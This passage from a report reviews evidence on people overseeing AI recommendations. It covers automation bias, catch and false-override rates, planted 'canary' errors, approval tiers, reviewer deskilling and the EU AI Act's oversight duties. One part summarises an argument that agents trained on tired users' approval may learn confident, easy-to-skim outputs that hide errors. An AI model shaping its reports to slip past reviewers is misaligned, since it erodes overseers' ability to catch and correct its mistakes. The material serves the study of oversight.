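CORA had selected the passages itself, so they were not independent evidence. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think citing such a passage may be more dangerous than giving no source. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its passages more generously. With 23 cases, the true share who would hold firm could plausibly be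 between 17 and 53 per cent.

### Harmful advice in working clinics

Data from real consultations are much scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where staff could press a button for GPT-4o's advice on a patient. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. A panel of doctors later judged that the advice contained something potentially harmful in 115 consultations, or 7.8 per cent. That is far closer to a realistic error rate than in most experiments, where a half or a third of the advice is wrong.

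Staff did not act on the harmful advice in 48 of the 115 cases. They adopted it partly in 42 and fully in 25. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Helpful advice appeared to have less effect. The panel found a safety problem in the first version of the notes for 547 consultations, and in 118 of these the model's advice led staff to remove or reduce the risk. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that staff acted on 58 per cent of the harmful advice but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. This makes it seem as if staff were drawn to the bad suggestions.

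A simpler explanation is that staff tend to leave their notes unchanged. They made no changes in response to the model in 62 per cent of consultations. When the team re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Leaving the notes unchanged counts as adopting harmful advice after such an endorsement and as ignoring good advice after a useful correction. This tendency could therefore explain part of both percentages. The panel's judgements were also uneven, with one reviewer responsible for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

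A later trial in primary care points to the same reluctance to change course. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a language model had given with a red alert, which meant it had flagged something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. The experts considered 918 pieces definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which must have come after advice they considered sound. Clinicians in this trial failed to use good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

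### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. The score summarises hundreds of items in government records, including earlier contact with child services and the courts. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

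Some time after the launch, it emerged that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs. Often, a database query had returned zero when the record contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the errors were small. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

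"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with correct inputs. The correct score could still have been a poor guide to a particular child's safety. Some differences also arose because the county's information about the adults in a case changed after the call, rather than from a mistake.

An obvious explanation is that the workers knew things the score left out. They had the caller's account, which was never an input to the model, and they could look up the records themselves. If the faulty query returned zero for a parent's earlier contact with child services, for example, the worker might have had that history on screen.

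But a worker could produce the same result without noticing any fault. Suppose a caller describes a child in serious danger, the correct score is 17, and the software shows 9. A worker who relies entirely on the call will order an investigation and appear to have overridden a bad score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed after the tool arrived, so workers weren't ignoring it completely, but they may have given it limited weight. This would still be useful oversight, because a reviewer who forms an opinion from evidence unaffected by the fault can correct an error without recognising it. However, the same worker will sometimes depart from a correct score.

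Having extra information isn't enough, however. The Kenyan clinicians had the patient in the room, while the model had only their notes, yet they still adopted at least part of the harmful advice more often than not. Radiologists, too, had the whole mammogram in front of them. The hotline differed in other ways. Its workers were expected to weigh the score alongside the call and the available resources, not to follow it in every case. They also had to make the decision themselves after seeing a number from 1 to 20, whereas a language model's treatment plan is ready to use. Either difference could matter as much as the extra information. A better test would separate the faulty scores by whether the worker could see the missing fact. If the workers' knowledge explains the result, they should have done better when they could see it.

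Correcting individual cases also doesn't reveal that the software is at fault. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had handled these alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to see.

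### When a person and a machine do better together

An agency considering an approval step needs to know whether the person and the machine together would do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Approving a recommendation is a decision, and combinations also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

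Catch rates and false overrides can explain this pattern. If the machine is right more often than its reviewer, the reviewer will be wrong in most of their disagreements, so the pair can outperform the machine alone only if the reviewer can tell when the machine is wrong. Doctors diagnosing complex cases couldn't do this in another randomised trial by Goh's group, which Sánchez reviews. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

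Few studies measure both of the rates that the break-even formula needs. One that does is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses and whose researchers planted wrong advice in just over half of the cases. For CORA, the two rates follow from the totals that Chanda and colleagues published:

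| | Nurse pilot | Doctors with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was wrong | 748 of 1,428 (52%) | 92 of 736 (12.5%) |
| Catch rate | 374 of 748 (50%) | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| False override rate | 112 of 680 (16%) | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Break-even error rate | 25% | 24% |

Review by either group would reduce the total number of errors only if the machine were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The figures for the nurses are approximate because the pilot counted 50 missing answers as rejections, and a nurse who rejects wrong advice doesn't necessarily choose the right treatment. The advice in the pilot was wrong often enough for review to be worthwhile, but CORA's was not. The doctors alone gave 215 wrong answers, CORA alone gave 92, and the doctors with CORA's help gave 128.

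Doctors clearly did better with CORA than without it, but they made more errors than CORA did alone. Which comparison matters depends on what a clinic would otherwise do. Adding CORA would help a clinic that now relies on doctors alone. But a clinic that had doctors approve CORA's answers as a safeguard would have more errors than if it accepted every answer unread. These were multiple-choice questions, though, with all the relevant facts in the text. Doctors who can examine the patient have information that CORA lacks, and might catch more than 34 per cent of its errors. The totals also count every error equally, even though some do more harm than others.

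Vaccaro and colleagues' average may understate how well people and AI can work together, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind that average. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Because the studies differed in many other ways, the comparison can only suggest that feedback was the cause. The finding is still discouraging for the vaccine pharmacist, who rarely gets such feedback.

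### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest trial in this field compared two ways of running a breast-screening programme by counting the cancers each found. It didn't try to measure whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Nearly 106,000 Swedish women took part. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. For the others, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also had the AI's output to help them while reading (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI group's procedure is a form of selective review, although a person still looked at every image.

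Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez brings them together with the trial's earlier reports:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

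Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers among some 53,000 women, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI; that number would have risen if the AI had led radiologists to overlook tumours that two unaided readers would have found. The difference could easily be chance, but the result met the standard the trial had set in advance for showing that the new procedure was no worse.

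This is compatible with the evidence that a missing AI prompt makes radiologists miss more cancers. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 90 of the tumours. Without its help, radiologists find 67 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10, for a total of 74. With its help, they find 77 of the 90 but only 4 of the other 10, for a total of 81. The split between marked and unmarked tumours is invented, but the totals are close to the trial's, and the loss on unmarked tumours is about as large as in the eye-tracking study. Radiologists could therefore be catching fewer of the AI's errors while the programme finds more cancer overall.

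The procedure is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist sees it. In a retrospective study, the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. About one in eight would therefore have gone to a single radiologist, who might also have found the low score reassuring. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent.

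A health service can use the Swedish results to decide whether to adopt this procedure without knowing how often radiologists corrected the AI, but it would need that figure to improve the procedure, for example by choosing which low-scoring images should get a second reader. The trial covered one AI system in one national programme, and it did not measure breast cancer deaths or how many of the extra tumours would never have caused harm.

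## Which measures help reviewers catch more errors?

Many remedies for automation bias work by making reviewers disagree with the machine more often. Reviewers then tend to catch more of the machine's errors, but they can also override more of its correct decisions, so an increase in overrides alone doesn't show that a remedy works. Researchers have tested some remedies on both kinds of error, while others are supported mostly by argument.

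### Deciding before seeing the advice

The pharmacist could write down how many doses each clinic should get before seeing the agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. They recommend it because people tend to agree with a decision they see before forming their own, and because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the plan.

In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to swap to make a meal healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

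In a smaller 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, however, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who first recorded a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The doctors who used CORA, the system that cites medical texts, had also all answered alone first, but they still sometimes abandoned a correct answer when CORA gave a different one.

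The main drawback is time. At three minutes a clinic, forty independent estimates would take two hours and remove much of the reason for having an agent. The department could instead ask for estimates on five randomly chosen clinics and any others in an outbreak area. The extra work is more worthwhile for trainees because it is also practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a supervision method in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's.

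### Explanations and confidence scores

Liu and colleagues conclude that explanations, which are supposed to let the reviewer judge the reasons as well as the answer, do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Explanations seem to help when they make an agent's decision easier to check. In maze experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong AI when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to verify, such as a route drawn on the maze. The pharmacist can check "stock reading from Monday, 03:10" with one phone call, but "based on current stock and expected demand" is too vague to check.

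Confidence scores take almost no effort to display. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed in 2020 that people relied more on a model's predictions when its stated confidence was high. The joint accuracy of the people and the model didn't improve, partly because the people had little knowledge that the model lacked. A score can also draw reviewers' attention away from an error like the one about Clinic 31, for which the agent would report full confidence.

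### A second reader

Adding a second reviewer can help or harm, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 allocations wrong, and two pharmacists review them independently, each catching 60 per cent of the wrong allocations and wrongly changing 5 per cent of the right ones. The last row also assumes that a third person settles disagreements correctly 80 per cent of the time.

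| Rule | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Either pharmacist can change the number | 84 | 88 | 104 |
| Both must want the change | 36 | 2 | 66 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 74 | 19 | 45 |

Letting either pharmacist change the number catches the most errors but leaves the department worse off than no review. Settling disagreements with a third opinion gives the best result, but it requires about 134 third opinions on top of 2,000 readings. Breast-screening programmes have long used this arrangement. Taylor and Potts pooled studies of it in 2008 and found that it detected more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer women for further tests.

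These gains disappear if the second reader isn't independent. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that the rules required two nurses to check, 36 had an independent check. For nearly all the rest, the first nurse told the second what to expect. Among doses that required double-checking, those that were double-checked did not have significantly fewer errors. A pharmacist who opens a plan that a colleague has already signed is in much the same position.

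### Approval tiers and required reasons

Approval tiers reserve the reviewer's attention for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. For example, the water utility's operator must approve a new chlorine dose, but a summary of last night's readings needs no approval. Software can enforce the tiers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the program that turns a language model's output into actions can hold selected actions at an approval checkpoint. They also warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene, which would happen here if too many actions were assigned to the top tier.

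Hospital drug warnings provide a rough test of whether sorting warnings by severity helps reviewers. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals that used the same warnings about dangerous drug combinations. One sorted them by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors followed 29 per cent of warnings at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. For the most severe combinations the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders. The comparison measures how often doctors followed the warnings, and they were probably right to ignore some of them.

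Review tiers work badly when dangerous errors look routine. A plan to send 50 doses is small and easy to reverse until the van leaves, so a tier based on shipment size would let it through without review. A tier that covers any clinic near a measles case would send the plan to a reviewer.

Many organisations also make reviewers give a reason for each override. A good reason is one that other people can use. A supplier who reads "sensor dead since Monday" can look for the same fault elsewhere, but can't learn anything from "professional judgement". Reviewers may not give their real reason, though, as with the Boston restaurant inspectors who cited distance.

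The rule also makes overriding harder than approving, which gives a tired reviewer a motive to approve. Strom and colleagues tested an extreme version in a randomised trial published in 2010. When a clinician tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic, the software blocked the order, with only a narrow exception. Clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of these warnings, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Questioning approvals too is one way to even out the burden. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, at high-stakes moments, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For Clinic 31, the approval rests on the assumption that the refrigerator is full.

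### Planted errors

A department usually can't calculate what share of errors its reviewers catch because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. It can estimate that share by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats since the 1990s, a practice called threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into one of them. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was a test. It also displays a message within seconds if the screener misses the threat, and the screener then looks at the real bag again. The screener gets feedback that real bags almost never provide, and a missed test puts no weapon on the aircraft because the threat is only an image.

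The planted pictures may also help screeners find more real threats by making threats appear less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people in a laboratory find more of the rare targets that followed.

Airport screening also shows what such scores miss. Hofer and Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that an airport needs a large, representative library of threat pictures and a lot of pooled data before it can judge an individual screener. They also advised allowing for the difficulty of each picture, since a gun seen end-on in a crowded bag is much harder to recognise than one lying flat. According to a leaked summary of tests by US government investigators, undercover teams got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches,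 whereas a planted picture tests only the person at the X-ray screen. The US Government Accountability Office also found in 2016 that the national data on planted images were incomplete.

How many planted errors does an estimate need? If c is the true catch rate and d is the margin of error the department will accept, the number for 95 per cent confidence is roughly

n = 3.84 × c × (1 − c) / d².

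For a catch rate near 60 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 92. A margin of 5 points takes 369. Here is what the department would know after the pharmacist had caught 60 per cent of different numbers of planted errors:

| Planted | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31–83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

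Ten planted errors are too few to tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one. Comparing two periods takes even more. The department would need about 150 planted errors before introducing a new screen and 150 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the screen had raised the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent.

At one planted error among forty allocations a week, it would take nearly two years to reach 100 planted errors. If the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, it makes only 0.8 real errors a week, fewer than the number planted. The planted errors would probably make the pharmacist more alert, which is a benefit while the planting continues, but the measured rate would no longer apply once it stopped. The national agency with 400 recommendations a day could plant four a day and reach 100 in five weeks, though this would measure the team's performance rather than each reviewer's.

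The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the department plants only absurd numbers, such as 4,000 doses for a village clinic, the pharmacist may catch them all and still miss every dead sensor. But a realistic sensor error is hard to fake. A careful pharmacist who phones Clinic 31 will hear from the nurse that the refrigerator is working, so the test would penalise the pharmacist for checking. The department would have to tell the nurse about the test beforehand or plant a clue on the screen, such as an old timestamp.

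The software must also reliably restore the true number after the pharmacist approves a false one, or the test itself will leave a clinic short. Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To estimate the false override rate, someone has to check how often reviewers changed correct recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and propose that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also point out that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to rank staff, reviewers have a reason to look for signs that an error was planted and pay less attention to the recommendations.

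### Staged loosening: Utah's acne prescriptions

An agency can also start with full approval and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an app from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI chooses from a preapproved set of treatments, using photographs of the face and structured medical information. It treats adults only, prescribes nothing to be swallowed, and doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027 and has three stages:

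1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

A hundred cases are enough to reveal common faults. If one prescription in ten were wrong, a competent doctor would almost certainly see several. They reveal very little about rare ones. The table shows how often a run of patients would contain no serious error at all, for different true error rates, counting one prescription per patient:

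| True rate of serious errors | None in 100 patients | None in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

If a doctor finds no serious errors in prescriptions for 100 patients, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of prescriptions are seriously wrong. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. Both limits assume that the doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor catches only half, the error rate could be nearly 6 per cent even when none are found in 100 patients.

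Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. That suggests up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients, each of which would be worth studying. But high agreement doesn't show that the recommendations were accurate, particularly if the clinicians saw them before making up their own minds.

Reviewers may never see rare kinds of patients, just as they may never see rare errors. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, but if one user in a hundred is pregnant, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first stage includes no pregnant patients. The company or the state could fill that gap by submitting a few dozen difficult, invented cases to see what the AI prescribes. That would be quicker than waiting for the weekly sample. A doctor must review about 3,000 prescriptions to have a 95 per cent chance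 of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000, which would take almost three years at 20 a week.

This risk is probably acceptable for acne cream. A doctor who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using the cream, usually before it has done more than irritate the skin. The same schedule would be far too short for insulin.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, has longer stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. It also included Doctronic's own analysis,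 which rated cases where the AI and clinicians had disagreed from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Because a medical professional had authorised every request, the lack of incidents was evidence about the AI and its reviewers together. When the state's medical board called for an immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) cited this review of every refill, a defence that was fair at that stage but won't apply to the later stages.

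### Doctors who approve an AI's draft

In the usual form of approval, a doctor decides whether to accept the machine's recommendation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system tested by Google that interviews patients by text but is also barred from giving them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contain advice. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a further consultation.

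In 60 invented cases, g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, as did early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors didn't know who had done each interview. According to an automated rating, the leading diagnosis was right in 82 per cent of g-AMIE's cases, 53 per cent of the early-career doctors' and 63 per cent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

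For diagnostic quality alone, it would have been better to leave g-AMIE's drafts unedited. Judging from the published percentages, the doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 cases, worsened them in 13, and left their quality unchanged in 43.

The count for diagnoses leaves out other useful edits that doctors made, such as removing invented details or adding advice to seek urgent care. The doctors were also new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. More fundamentally, the doctor sees only what the AI asked about, and would have to notice a missing question to catch a symptom that nobody mentioned. On average, g-AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either human group.

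### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual roles by having a language model check the clinician's work. The clinician examines the patient and writes the notes, and the model reviews them in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the three alerts it can show. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may ignore, and a red warning marks a serious one that the clinician must read before continuing. Because writing the notes already commits clinicians to a view before they see the model's response, pre-commitment takes no extra time.

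Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also had to loosen the threshold for red warnings about incomplete histories, which were appearing so often that clinicians might have begun to ignore them all.

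Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. In the visits that independent doctors rated, clinicians with the tool made 13 per cent fewer treatment errors and 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could easily be chance.

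The doctors rated the written notes, so some of the improvement may be in the note-taking. The biggest drop, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, where a reminder to write more down would have the most effect. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study themselves. In a later trial, clinicians often failed to follow red alerts that experts considered sound, which limits how much such warnings can achieve.

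Penda's experience also shows why it matters who looks for rare errors. Before the study, its own quality team checked 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians consulted by pressing a button, and found no unsafe advice. An outside panel reviewed what appears to be the same tool and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of consultations. If that rate also held under the team's standard, the chance of finding no unsafe advice in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, which is too low for bad luck to explain the gap. The panel probably used a stricter definition of harm, so a safety audit that finds no errors is hard to interpret without knowing what it counted as an error.

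### Deskilling and the colonoscopy study

All these measures depend on the assumption that reviewers remain good enough to recognise an error. The best-known challenge to that assumption is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without.

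| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The researchers compared the first two rows and found that doctors working without the AI detected adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients than before it was introduced (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be the loss of an established skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the AI had made the doctors less attentive when it was off.

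Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so busier doctors may have had less time to look. The patients in the months before and after may also have differed, because they were not randomly assigned. The last row of the table shows that even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered all the later figures.

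Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change of habit, such as waiting for a box to appear on the screen, seems more plausible and would be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign doctors to use the AI or continue without it, then have both groups work unaided on similar patients.

A study of airline pilots suggests that relying on automation weakens thinking skills before manual ones. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automated systems. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A reviewer's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

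People who start their careers using AI may never acquire the skill, a problem that Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". For example, a pharmacist who has only ever approved plans, and never calculated allocations by hand, may not notice that 50 doses is too few for a district with measles.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues generalise from such findings to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator practises less and knows less about the current situation, yet is still expected to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour summaries that sound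 confident and are easy to skim, which makes the next error harder to notice.

They consider three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that better tools are necessary. But reading an explanation critically takes the same mental abilities that the argument says are weakening, and no display can fix exhaustion or give an unqualified reviewer the right expertise.
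- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make agents worse.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no experiment, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. Attention clearly fades within a session, as it did for the people who tested a coding agent's permission requests. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner, and the colonoscopy study is some of the best available. The feedback loop is a plausible mechanism, but they describe it as "potential". A break may restore attention but won't bring back a lost skill, so these problems also need different remedies.

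The reply about adaptation is the weakest of the three. At Penda, the share of visits that first triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool. This seems to be at least partly learning, though some clinicians may only have learned what to type to avoid a warning. They may have improved because they still did the work themselves and the AI flagged problems, whereas a person who supervises an agent mostly watches it work.

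A decline in reviewers' skill doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Suppose the vaccine agent improves from 100 wrong allocations in 1,000 to 10, while the pharmacist's catch rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The number of missed errors still drops from 40 to 7. But this average leaves out the weeks when the decline is dangerous, because the agent is offline or the outbreak is unlike any before it and someone has to work out forty allocations from scratch.

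Mitchell and colleagues therefore want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. The Maeslant barrier's crews need this practice too, since the calculated risk that the gates stay open depends heavily on their training. At the health department, the pharmacist could plan the whole delivery by hand one Wednesday morning a month, before the agent's plan arrives at noon. This would take about two hours. The department could keep each plan and later compare it with what the clinics used, to see whether the pharmacist's own estimates were getting worse.

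## What does the law require, and who answers for a missed error?

A health department can largely decide for itself whether to give its pharmacist time to practise. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some decisions of this kind into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It splits the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

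### The EU's oversight duties

Article 14 of the Act concerns design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, the provider must supply a system that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions
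- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The list is close to the knowledge, observation, control and intervention that the pharmacist needed to catch the mistake about Clinic 31. The safe-state requirement would also cover the chlorine pump, which has to keep running when the operator stops the agent.

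Nothing on the list requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect, so a system that acts by itself while someone watches can comply. Article 14 requires prior confirmation for only one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule can have exceptions for police and border authorities. The duty on automation bias is also modest. Reviewers who are aware of the tendency may still give in to it, as some doctors in the Pakistani trial did despite their training.

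The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

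Article 26 sets no maximum workload and no minimum catch rate. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 72 seconds for each recommendation lacks the "necessary support", but no court has yet decided what that phrase covers. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when harm appears late. If an agency linked an illness to a treatment decision made a year earlier, the logs might already be gone.

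### Which systems are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. It also classes AI as high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms would normally fall into this group.

To explain the categories, the Commission published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines aren't binding, though national regulators are expected to follow them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and its companion page, *Essential Services*:

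| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Recommending where to send crews to contain a wildfire | Yes |
| Forecasting floods or the spread of wildfires | No |
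| Dividing limited hours of home care among people who need it | Yes |

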